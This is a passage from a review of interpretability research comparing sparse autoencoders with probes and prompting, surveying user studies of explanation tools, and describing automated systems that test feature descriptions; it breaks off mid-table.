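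SAEs gave no average improvement in harder conditions either. The researchers reduced the training data to as few as two examples and made positive examples as rare as 5%. They also mislabeled up to half of the training examples. For this test, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression because wrong labels would have made the validation scores unreliable.

A fourth test used a different kind of text from the training data, and SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not activate on the French phrase. Someone who relied on the description would have expected the feature to work in both languages.

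Weak baselines can make SAEs look better than they are. An earlier study reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, these probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. But when they added a baseline that also used the whole text, and let both the SAE probes and the baselines choose between the last token and the whole text, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

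### Detecting and steering 500 given concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 given concepts. Detection means deciding whether a text contains a concept. Steering means making a model express the concept, for instance by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers. With an SAE, the user steers by adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activations while the model writes.

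A language model wrote the texts that contained each concept. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept. The detection test included difficult negative examples, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense. For steering, another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these three scores, so a zero on any of them made it zero.

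The table shows averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction per concept for both tasks.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
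| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, using the feature that the concept came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, using a feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

The 500 concepts came from a public list of descriptions of the SAE's own features. Each feature should therefore have detected the concept in its description well, but the average AUC was only 0.695. Using labelled examples to choose the feature raised it to 0.917, so much of the detection failure was due to poor descriptions rather than a lack of useful features. Wu and colleagues say that the method used to produce the list favours concepts tied to single words and misses more abstract ones.

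Word counts scored almost as well as the better SAE method, which suggests that many of the concepts could be detected from vocabulary alone. The detection scores are therefore weaker evidence about abstract concepts than a test of 500 concepts might imply. The steering scores don't have this weakness, and the SAE steered far worse than prompting however the researchers chose the feature. Good detection did not ensure good steering for other methods either, since the linear probe was among the best at detection and among the worst at steering.

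### Finding concepts that predict an outcome

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) start with an outcome and look for concepts that predict it. For example, they ask what makes people click on headlines. Their method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps. First, they train an SAE on text embeddings, which are lists of 1,536 numbers that represent the meaning of each text. They then use a regression to select features that predict the outcome:

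minimise (1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁.

Here y contains the outcomes for N texts, Z contains their feature values, and β contains a weight for each feature. The penalty λ makes most weights zero, leaving a short list of features. In the third step, a language model describes each remaining feature, and each description becomes a hypothesis.

The researchers tested HypotheSAEs on three real datasets, relating headlines to engagement, speeches in the US Congress to the speaker's party, and restaurant reviews to ratings. Of the 60 hypotheses it produced, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of the three baseline methods. If no hypothesis were true, 60 tests at the 0.05 level would produce about three significant results. On three synthetic datasets with known answers, HypotheSAEs beat the baselines by at least 0.06 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and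 recall. It also used a tenth to a hundredth of the computing of recent methods that rely on language models throughout.

Some of the findings are unsurprising, such as that reviewers who plan to return to a restaurant rate it higher. Others are less obvious, such as that headlines mentioning surprise or shock got more engagement, while headlines with a question directed at the reader got less. Movva and colleagues say they found hypotheses on two of the datasets that earlier detailed analyses had missed. Peng, Movva and colleagues report that human raters judged the SAE hypotheses more helpful than those from the baselines.

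The third step is where HypotheSAEs is most likely to go wrong, because a feature may predict clicks when its description does not. Movva and colleagues work out how much predictive power a poor description can lose. Let Z be 1 when the feature is active and Ẑ be 1 when the text contains the concept in the description. If the outcome Y lies between 0 and 1, the separation score is

S(Ẑ) = |average Y when Ẑ = 1 − average Y when Ẑ = 0|,

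with S(Z) defined in the same way. Of the texts that contain the concept, precision is the share in which the feature is active. Of the texts in which the feature is active, recall is the share that contain the concept. Movva and colleagues prove that

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0)).

Suppose a feature is active in 5% of headlines, and those headlines score 0.30 higher for engagement than the rest. If the concept is also present in 5% of headlines, and precision and recall are both 0.85, then δ is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, so the concept itself must make a difference of at least 0.14. If precision and recall are both 0.60, δ is 0.42, and the formula no longer guarantees that the concept makes any difference.

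Automatic descriptions of features are sometimes wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A hypothesis based on that description would have been wrong even though the feature was informative.

Other researchers have changed the statistical steps. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an SAE trained on an outside collection of texts, so the candidate features exist before anyone looks at the data under study. The user still has to correct for testing many of them. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) accounts for conditions the researcher names, such as the policy area of a speech, when selecting features. A phrase might be more typical of one party in tax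 debates and of the other in defence debates. A search over all the speeches together could miss it because the two differences cancel out.

A search for what makes people click is an exploratory query about readers, not about a model. HypotheSAEs uses a model to represent the headlines but doesn't study how that model works, so the search is closer to Tukey's exploration of data than to the engineer's problem. However, the engineer could use the same steps on text that a model has written. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a study that did this with two sizes of the language model OLMo2 and found that the larger one was better at archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would". *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* also applies SAEs to data from models, because SAEs provide a large set of hypotheses that nobody has to write in advance.

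### Finding a plan inside a model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that a model uses while writing. They studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it reproduces the outputs of parts of the network rather than its own input. The researchers used it to diagram how features influence one another and the next word.

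In one experiment, the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, combining rhyme and meaning only when it reached the last word. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. This fits Gelman's point about exploration, since the result was surprising only because the researchers had expected something else.

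The diagram describes the transcoder, which only approximates the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the finding on the model itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and strengthened a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word, but only at the line break. This second step was a validation query because they had a named concept and a prediction.

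The researchers ran a similar test by asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model correctly gives as Austin. The diagram showed features for Texas between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin would not explain this, although they found signs that the model also uses such a shortcut.

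Lindsey and colleagues chose the names and groupings of features before measuring the effects of their changes, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results. Some of the agreement with the diagrams was still automatic, because their procedure fixes activity in the earlier layers. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" presents its examples as successful cases, not as a representative sample. The diagrams gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in about half of the poems. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. The search results don't show which of these happened, so failing to find a plan is weak evidence that there was none.

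### Known and unknown concepts

After the two benchmarks, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would make SAE research a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the negative results apply only to tasks where the user supplies the concept, such as detection and steering. In hypothesis generation and the study of rhyme, the concept is the result. They conclude that SAEs are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. The five researchers also developed HypotheSAEs, so they are partly defending their own method.

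They call a concept "unknown" when the user cannot say beforehand that it answers her question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

One reason Kantamneni and colleagues give is that an SAE loses information. The encoder computes z from x, so z cannot contain anything about the text that x lacks, and the reconstruction is imperfect. A probe trained on x therefore has more information to use. This explains the results with plenty of data well, but it explains the small-sample results less well, because a few meaningful features could have made up for the lost information there, as they had expected. They suggest that even a perfect list of the model's features might offer only a small advantage.

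For steering, Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that developers train language models to follow instructions, so asking them for a concept usually works. But a prompt or a probe cannot easily produce a list of unknown concepts that meet some condition. Wu and colleagues partly agree, noting that their supervised methods require the concepts to be known in advance and could complement SAEs.

Peng, Movva and colleagues also argue that discovery can tolerate an unreliable feature because a later check can catch the mistake. If a feature leads a researcher to suspect that surprise in headlines increases clicks, she can have every headline labeled for surprise and compare the clicks without using the feature. In detection or steering, the user relies on the feature itself, so its errors directly affect the result.

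This argument is convincing for false alarms but does not cover misses. If the SAE has no feature for a concept, or the regression does not select it, the concept is never checked. Lost information is therefore also a problem for discovery. When the question is about a model, marking texts can only confirm an association. Learning whether the model uses the concept requires an intervention, like the one Lindsey and colleagues made at the line break.

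The difference between known and unknown concepts also does not match the difference between validation and exploratory queries.

| Task | Concept | Type of query |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a name belongs to a basketball player | Given | Neither, because the question is about the text |
| Make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge | Given | Neither, because the user is changing the model |
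| Find what predicts clicks on headlines | Found | Exploratory, about readers |
| Find which features are active before a line of verse | Found | Exploratory, about the model |
| Suppress "rabbit" and see whether the rhyme changes | Given | Validation, about the model |

Steering acts on a concept without testing an expectation about the model, whereas an intervention like the one on "rabbit" uses the same technique to test a prediction. A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model relies on it, so detection is not a validation query about the model either. The two benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about how well SAEs work for validation queries. In the rhyme experiment, features learned without labels were useful for testing a known concept as well as for finding it.

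### Discovery without an SAE

Kantamneni and colleagues did test one kind of discovery, looking for flaws in datasets such as a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One SAE feature separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then saw that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. This counts as a discovery because nobody had suspected punctuation.

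However, an ordinary probe revealed the same flaw. The researchers ran their logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it, too, responded most strongly to punctuation. The user of such a probe has to supply the label, "written by ChatGPT", but doesn't need to know which feature distinguishes that text. This is a counterexample to a strict version of the known-unknown argument, although the researchers had already found the punctuation flaw with the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that a probe finds only the most relevant broad pattern, while an SAE can separate several patterns.

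They found another flaw in a collection of sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or not. One SAE feature responded to sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked wrong. Logistic regression also picked out such sentences. 25% of the labels were incorrect, according to a majority vote of three language models. The single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. A probe trained on faulty labels can learn their errors, whereas the SAE had learned its feature without labels.

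*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) introduces ExperiGen, a newer competitor to HypotheSAEs in which language-model agents propose and test hypotheses. The paper reports that ExperiGen finds more statistically significant hypotheses than HypotheSAEs at every dataset size, and that the computation it needs grows at a similar rate. The number of significant hypotheses does not measure how useful or different they are, but the result weakens the claim that SAEs have a special advantage in discovery.

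### Better results on known concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues discuss two objections to their position. The first is that the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts. They reply that many fields have important questions about unknown ones. The second is that the distinction is too sharp, because SAEs could also become good at working with known concepts. They accept this possibility and cite several encouraging results on steering and on removing knowledge from models.

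*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) supports the second objection. It tested SAEs on AxBench again, using a procedure that selects and describes their features with the help of labelled examples. In the original benchmark, SAEs scored 0.165, LoRA 0.615 and prompting 0.894. With the new procedure, SAEs steered nearly as well as LoRA, though still much worse than prompting. The procedure also gives up one of the main attractions of an SAE, which is that it needs no labels. But when Jørgensen and Hansen used only the parts of the procedure that interpret features, the chosen features still had surprisingly strong effects on the concepts in their labels.

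Together with the jump from 0.695 to 0.917 in detection, this suggests that choosing and describing features causes much of the trouble on known concepts. Discovery has the same weakness, since it ends with an automatic description, but the later check protects it. The part of Peng, Movva and colleagues' argument about that check therefore holds up better than the part about lost information.

### Different runs, different features

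The check is limited by the list of candidates, which depends partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B and an SAE with 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. They saw the same effect in three language models and several types of SAE, and it was stronger with TopK SAEs than with those that add a penalty to the loss. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break down activations, not a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

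This matters little to someone who wants a few hypotheses about headlines and will test each one, but it matters more to an engineer who wants to know everything a model relies on. If "hospital name" is missing from her list, another run might have included it. She could train several SAEs and combine their lists, but that would take more computing and give her more candidates to test.

Even a feature that recurs may be weak evidence of what the model has learned. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs trained on randomly initialised language models also produced interpretable features. A randomised network is therefore a useful baseline for SAEs, as it is for probes.

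In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a more optimistic account of the instability. They assume that a model builds its representation of every text from a fixed set of basic features, using only a few at a time. They prove that, if this assumption holds and K is chosen suitably, SAEs of increasing size should recover more and more of these features, starting with the most common in the training data.

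The researchers tested the theory on two large embedding models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE. When the researchers trained SAEs on five different collections of text, each pair of SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, a standard way of finding directions in data, most pairs shared none and no pair shared more than 15%.

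Earlier researchers had found that a broad feature in a small SAE can split into narrower ones in a larger SAE, so that the broad concept disappears from the list. The theory also predicts that the broad concept will return when the SAE is larger still. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found examples of this in hierarchies of places, species and word prefixes.

The 70% does not contradict Paulo and Belrose's 30%. The 70% is for the features of a small SAE, which should be the most common ones, and a larger SAE offers more chances of a match. The 30% is for a large SAE, which also contains many rare features. The models also differ. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg studied embeddings of whole texts, while Paulo and Belrose studied layers inside language models.

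If the theory is right, common concepts should appear on the list reliably, and rare ones only when the SAE is large enough. A fault that affects one text in 100,000 is therefore among the most likely to be missing. An engineer with only a vague suspicion that something is wrong with medical advice could train the SAE on medical conversations, where the concept she needs may be more common.

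## How people explore and check when given explanation tools

A list of features helps an engineer only if she notices the suspicious entry and checks it. Four of SECA's five designers later watched people try to do both. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each with a faulty image classifier. The interface had explanations to browse and a page for typing queries.

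### Debugging a bird classifier

The participants took over a classifier of ten bird species from a fictional intern and had to decide whether a company could deploy it. The researchers had planted faults in the classifier through their choice of photographs. In the training set, every gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus and no other bird did. Some woodpeckers in the test set had no cactus, so this fault caused visible mistakes. The classifier also learned to recognise hooded mergansers by the water around them. The test photographs of mergansers also showed water, so the classifier identified them correctly even though it was relying on the background.

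Participants could open the interface's pages in any order. One page showed a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier mistook each species for each of the others. Clicking a cell brought up its photographs, their saliency maps and a list of concepts from SECA. Other pages listed the concepts for the whole dataset and described what an expert would look for in each species. On the query page, participants typed features, chose how to combine them, and saw how often they occurred with each prediction.

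Two-thirds of the participants identified bugs. On average, they found 3.5 bugs and a suitable remedy for each, and the best found seven. The researchers first let them explore and then raised four particular failures with them, so they did not find all of these bugs unaided. Three experienced participants found fewer than two bugs. They did not want to debug by looking at the classifier's features, and the researchers left them out of the plotted results.

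Participants followed no standard sequence of steps. Everyone browsed, but only half used the query page. Most started from a large error in the confusion matrix and compared photographs and saliency maps until they suspected a feature. Some became suspicious when they saw an odd entry, such as "water" or "branch", in a list of concepts. Others compared the expert's description with what the classifier seemed to be using. In each case, participants moved from browsing to checking once they had a specific feature in mind.

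How participants checked an idea depended on where it came from. Those who had noticed a feature in a few saliency maps looked at more maps, or looked for the feature in the list of concepts. Those who had noticed it in the list looked for it in individual photographs. Participants who used queries did so mainly to check ideas, for example to see whether a feature occurred only in images where the classifier made a particular mistake. Some ran two queries that differed by one feature and compared the results. Three participants said queries were most efficient for someone who already knows what tends to go wrong. One of them works with X-rays, where a classifier may rely on part of a pacemaker, and would have liked to query such features directly.

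These checks were less independent than they may have seemed to participants. SECA's concepts come from saliency maps, so finding "cactus" in both the maps and the list shows that the pattern is common, but not that the maps are faithful. The query page used the same concepts and could not rerun the classifier on a photograph with the cactus removed. Participants could therefore follow up a suspicion carefully without testing it on new data or by intervention.

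Participants rarely looked for faults behind correct predictions. Balayn and colleagues report that they did not think of such faults unless nudged, although some found one while investigating a visible mistake. A high accuracy score for mergansers, for example, gave them no reason to open the photographs. Similarly, participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study who were not told about a possible spurious signal had no reason to suspect one.

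The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many bugs the participants would have found with only the photographs and the confusion matrix. Balayn and colleagues report that most people in their earlier interviews, who had few or no explanations, did not check their hypotheses. They think offering varied explanations encourages people to check. But the people in those interviews were discussing a hypothetical model, which gave them much less to check.

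### Were users seeking confirmation?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, or to give such evidence too much weight. Balayn and colleagues describe a clear case in which a participant decided, after seeing a few images, that the classifier relied too much on colour for most species. The participant then took images of other species as confirmation, without working out which colours or species were affected or searching for other bugs. Since most birds have some distinctive colour, almost any photograph would have seemed to fit.

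Other participants formed a wrong hypothesis from very few images and never checked it. This is also a failure of validation, although these participants were not selecting favourable evidence. Participants seldom questioned the explanations themselves. Only two asked how the software computed the saliency maps, and four questioned whether the lists of concepts were faithful.

Data scientists working with tables of data also trusted their tools too readily. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Six participants used a generalised additive model (GAM), whose prediction depends on a sum of separate curves,

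score = f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …,

so that a user can plot the effect of each feature. The other five used SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for each prediction among the features according to a rule from game theory.

The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. This change imitated a common way of filling in missing values and produced a spike in predicted income at 38. They then directed each participant to the affected feature by asking about the relationship between age and income, but did not mention a fault.

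Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong with age, and only one noticed that a single type of employer appeared under three names. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. But they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Some participants explained suspicious results away. One saw the spike at 38, admitted not knowing the reason for it, and concluded that it made sense. Another ran a separate statistical test and reported, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" But the test used the same altered data, so its agreement with SHAP could not show whether the data were sound.

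The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw genuine explanations. The rest saw explanations with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. Both groups were about equally confident that the explanations were reasonable. Those who saw the rearranged versions were less confident in the model, but they did not rate it as significantly less ready for deployment. Overall, about two-thirds of participants gave the model a favourable deployment rating.

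Confirmation bias is one possible reason, but Kaur and colleagues did not measure it. That would have required recording what each participant believed about the model beforehand, then seeing which evidence they looked for. Participants who accepted the rearranged explanations seem more likely to have been deferring to the tool, since someone trying to confirm their own ideas about income should have objected when trivial features came first. Several participants said they trusted the tools because they were publicly available or popular, and one thought SHAP "must be doing something right". Participants may also have wanted the model to be ready for use and interpreted everything in that light.

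Many participants did not understand the charts. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score shown in an explanation of a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for an explanation of the whole model. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. The GAM charts were easier to read than the SHAP charts, so a clearer display might prevent some of these mistakes without changing anyone's attitude to evidence.

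### Choosing questions or reading a report

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, tested whether people learn more from explanations when they choose the questions. They recruited 200 people online, most with little technical knowledge, and showed them a model trained on the same kind of income data. One group clicked on questions from a menu and got the answers in a chat window. The other group read all the answers in a single report.

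Participants first guessed the income of several people without help. They then studied examples with explanations, answering a practice question after each one. Finally, they returned to the people from the first test and guessed what the model would predict for them. The group that chose its questions and the group that read a report had done about equally well at the start, but the group that chose its questions did better on the final test. The reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of this group had about a 65% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen reader of the report.

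The paper's introduction and conclusion report this result as p < 0.004, while the results section reports an average p of 0.004 over 100 runs of the scoring procedure. Both figures fit a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.008, which is still significant. The groups did not differ significantly on the practice questions, in confidence, or in how well they thought they understood the model.

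A larger concern is that the analysis includes only 107 of the 200 participants. Mindlin and colleagues removed people who finished too quickly or failed attention checks. They also removed anyone who justified a final answer by citing "work-life balance", an attribute they had filled with random values. These rules exclude inattentive people, but also people who misunderstood the model after studying the explanations. If one format led to more of these misunderstandings than the other, the exclusions would distort the comparison.

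The experiment also does not show why the chat worked better. People who used it chose their questions, but they also received the answers one at a time, while the other group saw a full page at once. A third group could have received the answers one at a time in an order someone else chose. If that group had done as well as the chat group, the benefit would have come from the pacing, not the choice.

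Five of the seven questions on the menu were exploratory, for example which attributes had the biggest impact on a prediction. Another was what would happen if one named attribute changed and the rest stayed the same. This is close to a validation query, although the user does not have to state an expectation. The remaining question was about the data, for example how the ages were distributed.

Mindlin and colleagues compared the 15 users of the chat who improved most with 15 who did not improve. The successful users typically asked for the most important attributes first and then asked what would happen if a single attribute changed. The unsuccessful users more often began with a single attribute, and they asked fewer questions before moving on. The comparison does not show that getting an overview first caused the improvement, though that order seems sensible. More motivated people may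 have asked more questions. The question about the most important attributes was also at the top of the menu, so some of the successful users may have been working down the list.

### Talking to an expert

A menu of questions cannot help someone who wants to ask something else. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) let 60 university students and staff type any question they liked about an explanation of an image classifier. The participants believed they were talking to an AI system, but a human expert wrote the replies. Another 60 people spent 15 minutes reading the explanation on their own.

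Before and after this, participants chose the most accurate of three classifiers. All three classifiers gave the same answers for the images shown, so participants could only use the explanations to tell them apart. Some participants saw explanations from LIME, which marks the regions that mattered most in a simplified model of the classifier. The rest saw Grad-CAM, which lays a coloured heatmap over the image. The table shows the average proportion of correct choices, where guessing would give about 0.33.

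| Explanation | Conversation: before | Conversation: after | Reading: before | Reading: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Conversation clearly helped, but the type of explanation mattered much more. People who read Grad-CAM explanations without discussing them did far better than people who discussed LIME explanations with an expert.

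Much of the benefit of conversation may have come from teaching participants and not from better queries. Of the 397 questions the researchers collected, 153 were about machine learning in general or how well such models perform, and 186 were about what explanation methods are and how they work. Only 42 were requests for something new, such as a different explanation or a comparison between methods. Several participants thought the heatmap showed the animals' temperature and that the classifier relied on heat. This misunderstanding would have made any further query about the classifier useless, but the expert could correct it.

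Trust in the explanation method rose by almost 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after a conversation with an expert, but hardly changed after reading alone. Greater trust was appropriate here because Zhang and colleagues had selected images for which the better classifier also had the more sensible explanation. They did not test whether an expert's help would also make people trust a misleading explanation. Given the studies of over-trust, it would be important to know this before replacing the expert with software.

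### Typed questions and ranked lists

In *INTERROLANG* (2023), Feldhus, Wang and colleagues describe a system that converts each typed question about a language classifier into an operation it can run. If a user asks for the three most important keywords for the label "hate speech", the system identifies the operation as ranking words over the whole dataset and fills in the number three and the label. It then runs the operation and puts the result into a written reply. Users can also pick a ready-made question and edit it.

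The system can serve both kinds of query. Its keyword ranking answers an exploratory query. For a validation query, a user who suspects that the classifier reacts to the word "ugly" can enter a harmless sentence containing it and see the prediction. Other operations alter a text until the prediction changes. Feldhus and colleagues suggest forming hypotheses from importance scores and written explanations, then checking them with the altered texts.

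The operations meant for checking worked less well in practice. Ten students rated individual replies and judged only 27% of the counterfactuals helpful. A counterfactual is a version of the text altered to change the prediction, and the software that wrote them often failed to produce one. In a second study, six people used the explanations to predict the classifier's output. They found word importance scores helpful in 83% of the cases where they used them, and counterfactuals in 25%. Both studies were very small, and four of the six people in the second were among the paper's authors.

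The system can also misinterpret a typed question. On questions from the student users, its best version chose the correct operation and details 79% to 84% of the time, depending on the task. That version used a small language model with 110 million parameters, so a newer model would probably do better. Misinterpretation is especially harmful for validation queries, because a user may mistake a correct answer to a different question for confirmation.

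According to Kaur and colleagues, the computer scientists Weld and Bansal recommend tools that start with an explanation and let people examine it in more detail or compare explanations from several methods. A user who notices something odd can then follow it up, even if she could not have typed a precise query at the start.

An empty query box seems to suit people who already have a hypothesis. The bird study is consistent with this, since only half the participants used the query page, mainly to check suspicions. But the participants were also more familiar with images than with queries, and four of them used the query page to explore the dataset. A list without a query box isn't enough for everyone either. One of Kaur and colleagues' participants said that "without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate what the tool tells me."

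A ranked list gives such users somewhere to start, but it may lead everyone to the same few features. In the bird study, participants found common features through the rankings and understood rare failures better from individual photographs. Only two participants could suggest a plausible cause for the one goldfinch the classifier mistook for a woodpecker. The confusion matrix drew attention to visible mistakes and away from hidden faults. These observations suggest that a display influences what people investigate, but they do not measure how much.

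None of these experiments directly compares a query box with a ranked list. To measure the effect of ranking, researchers could show the same features in different orders and record which ones people investigate. Kaur and colleagues came closest when they rearranged the feature names, but this changed which feature came first and also made the explanation false. The two larger dialogue experiments tested whether choosing questions or talking to an expert improves understanding. Their participants had to predict a model's output or choose the best model, and were not asked to find a fault that nobody had mentioned.

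Several participants in the bird study wanted the interface to pick out suspicious features automatically. Balayn and colleagues advise against automating too much, because it is not always clear whether a feature is a fault. For example, a cactus is a reasonable clue in some photographs of Gila woodpeckers, which live among cacti. Balayn and colleagues prefer an interface that suggests what to do next and warns about common misreadings. In their study, participants who were stuck often made progress once the researchers described how other people had used the explanations.

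An interface could also ask users what they expect before it shows them a list. This would follow Gelman's advice to make expectations explicit, and it would record which hypotheses came before the evidence. Mindlin and colleagues similarly had participants guess each person's income before seeing the model's prediction, but both groups did this, so the experiment does not show whether guessing helped.

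## Automated systems that propose an explanation and then test it

Some of the people who debugged the bird classifier never checked their first idea, and others checked it against the same evidence they had drawn it from. Software can record every hypothesis and test each one before showing it to anyone. Researchers described several systems of this kind in 2026.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIEVE, which names a concept that seems to activate a neuron in an image classifier, then generates new images of that concept to see whether the neuron responds. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces FeatureExplainer, which compares rival descriptions of a feature in a language model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*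 (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) evaluates HYVE, which explains the components of a circuit by interfering with them. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that proposes how a model's behaviour changed as it learned to play the board game Diplomacy.

| System | Where hypotheses come from | Is the test on new data? | Can the test refute a hypothesis? | Is the test causal? | Can users enter their own? |
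|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIEVE | The images that activate a neuron most | Yes, generated images | Yes | For what activates the neuron, not for what the classifier does with it | No |
| FeatureExplainer | The texts that activate a feature most, an existing label, or the user | Yes, newly written texts | Yes | For what activates the feature; its effect on the output is an optional test | Yes |
| HYVE | Observations of a component | New measurements, but not necessarily new inputs | Yes | Yes | No |
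| Diplomacy study | SAE features and summaries of games | No, passages from the same training run | Only in part | No, apart from one experiment with prompts | No |

### Generating images of a concept

SIEVE examines neurons in a classifier's second-to-last layer. It first runs a large set of photographs through the classifier and removes neurons that don't respond selectively, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times their median. For each remaining neuron, SIEVE takes the 20 photographs with the highest activation, crops them to the most active area and groups similar crops. A vision-language model then picks the two concepts from a fixed list that best match each group.

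To test a concept, an image generator draws new pictures of it. SIEVE calculates

activation rate = share of generated images whose activation is above T,

where T is a level that only 1% of the original photographs exceed. For one neuron in the classifier ResNet-18, the photographs suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat, so only the coat passed.

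In a larger classifier, ResNet-50, SIEVE's concepts had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Part of this lead exists because Ji and colleagues discard every concept whose rate is below the initial average and then average the rest. If five concepts had rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, this would raise the average from 0.6 to 0.8 without improving any description. When they left out the verification step, the average was 73%, a fairer figure to compare with 58%.

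Discarding doubtful concepts still helps readers of the results. But the test can reject a correct concept if the generator draws it badly. SIEVE's average rate was 75% for a classifier trained on satellite images, compared with 84% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated satellite pictures looked little like photographs taken from above.

SIEVE also tests only images that should activate the neuron if the explanation is right. If the neuron responds to any furry animal, pictures of curly coats will activate it, and the explanation "curly dense coat" will pass even though it is too narrow. Pictures of animals with straight coats would reveal the mistake.

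A high activation rate also doesn't show that the classifier uses the neuron. Ji and colleagues checked this separately for a neuron in ResNet-50 that responded to cats' eyes. Switching it off reduced accuracy mainly for cats and related animals, as the description would suggest.

### A French feature and its matched controls

FeatureExplainer tests a description of a feature on two sets of texts. A language model writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the description is right, and 12 matched controls that resemble them but should not activate it. The software runs all 24 through the model under study and records the feature's activity.

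One feature of Gemma 2, a language model from Google, shows why the controls matter. The texts that activated it most included informal French messages about technical problems. A language model that saw the strongest examples described the feature as "Expressions related to knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting". This description fits the subject of the messages but omits that they are in French.

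Consider four kinds of text that could test this description and two alternatives.

| Text | Prediction of "technology" | Prediction of "informal French" | Prediction of "informal French about technology" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal French message about a printer | Active | Active | Active |
| The same message in English | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Informal French message about a recipe | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
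| English message about a recipe | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

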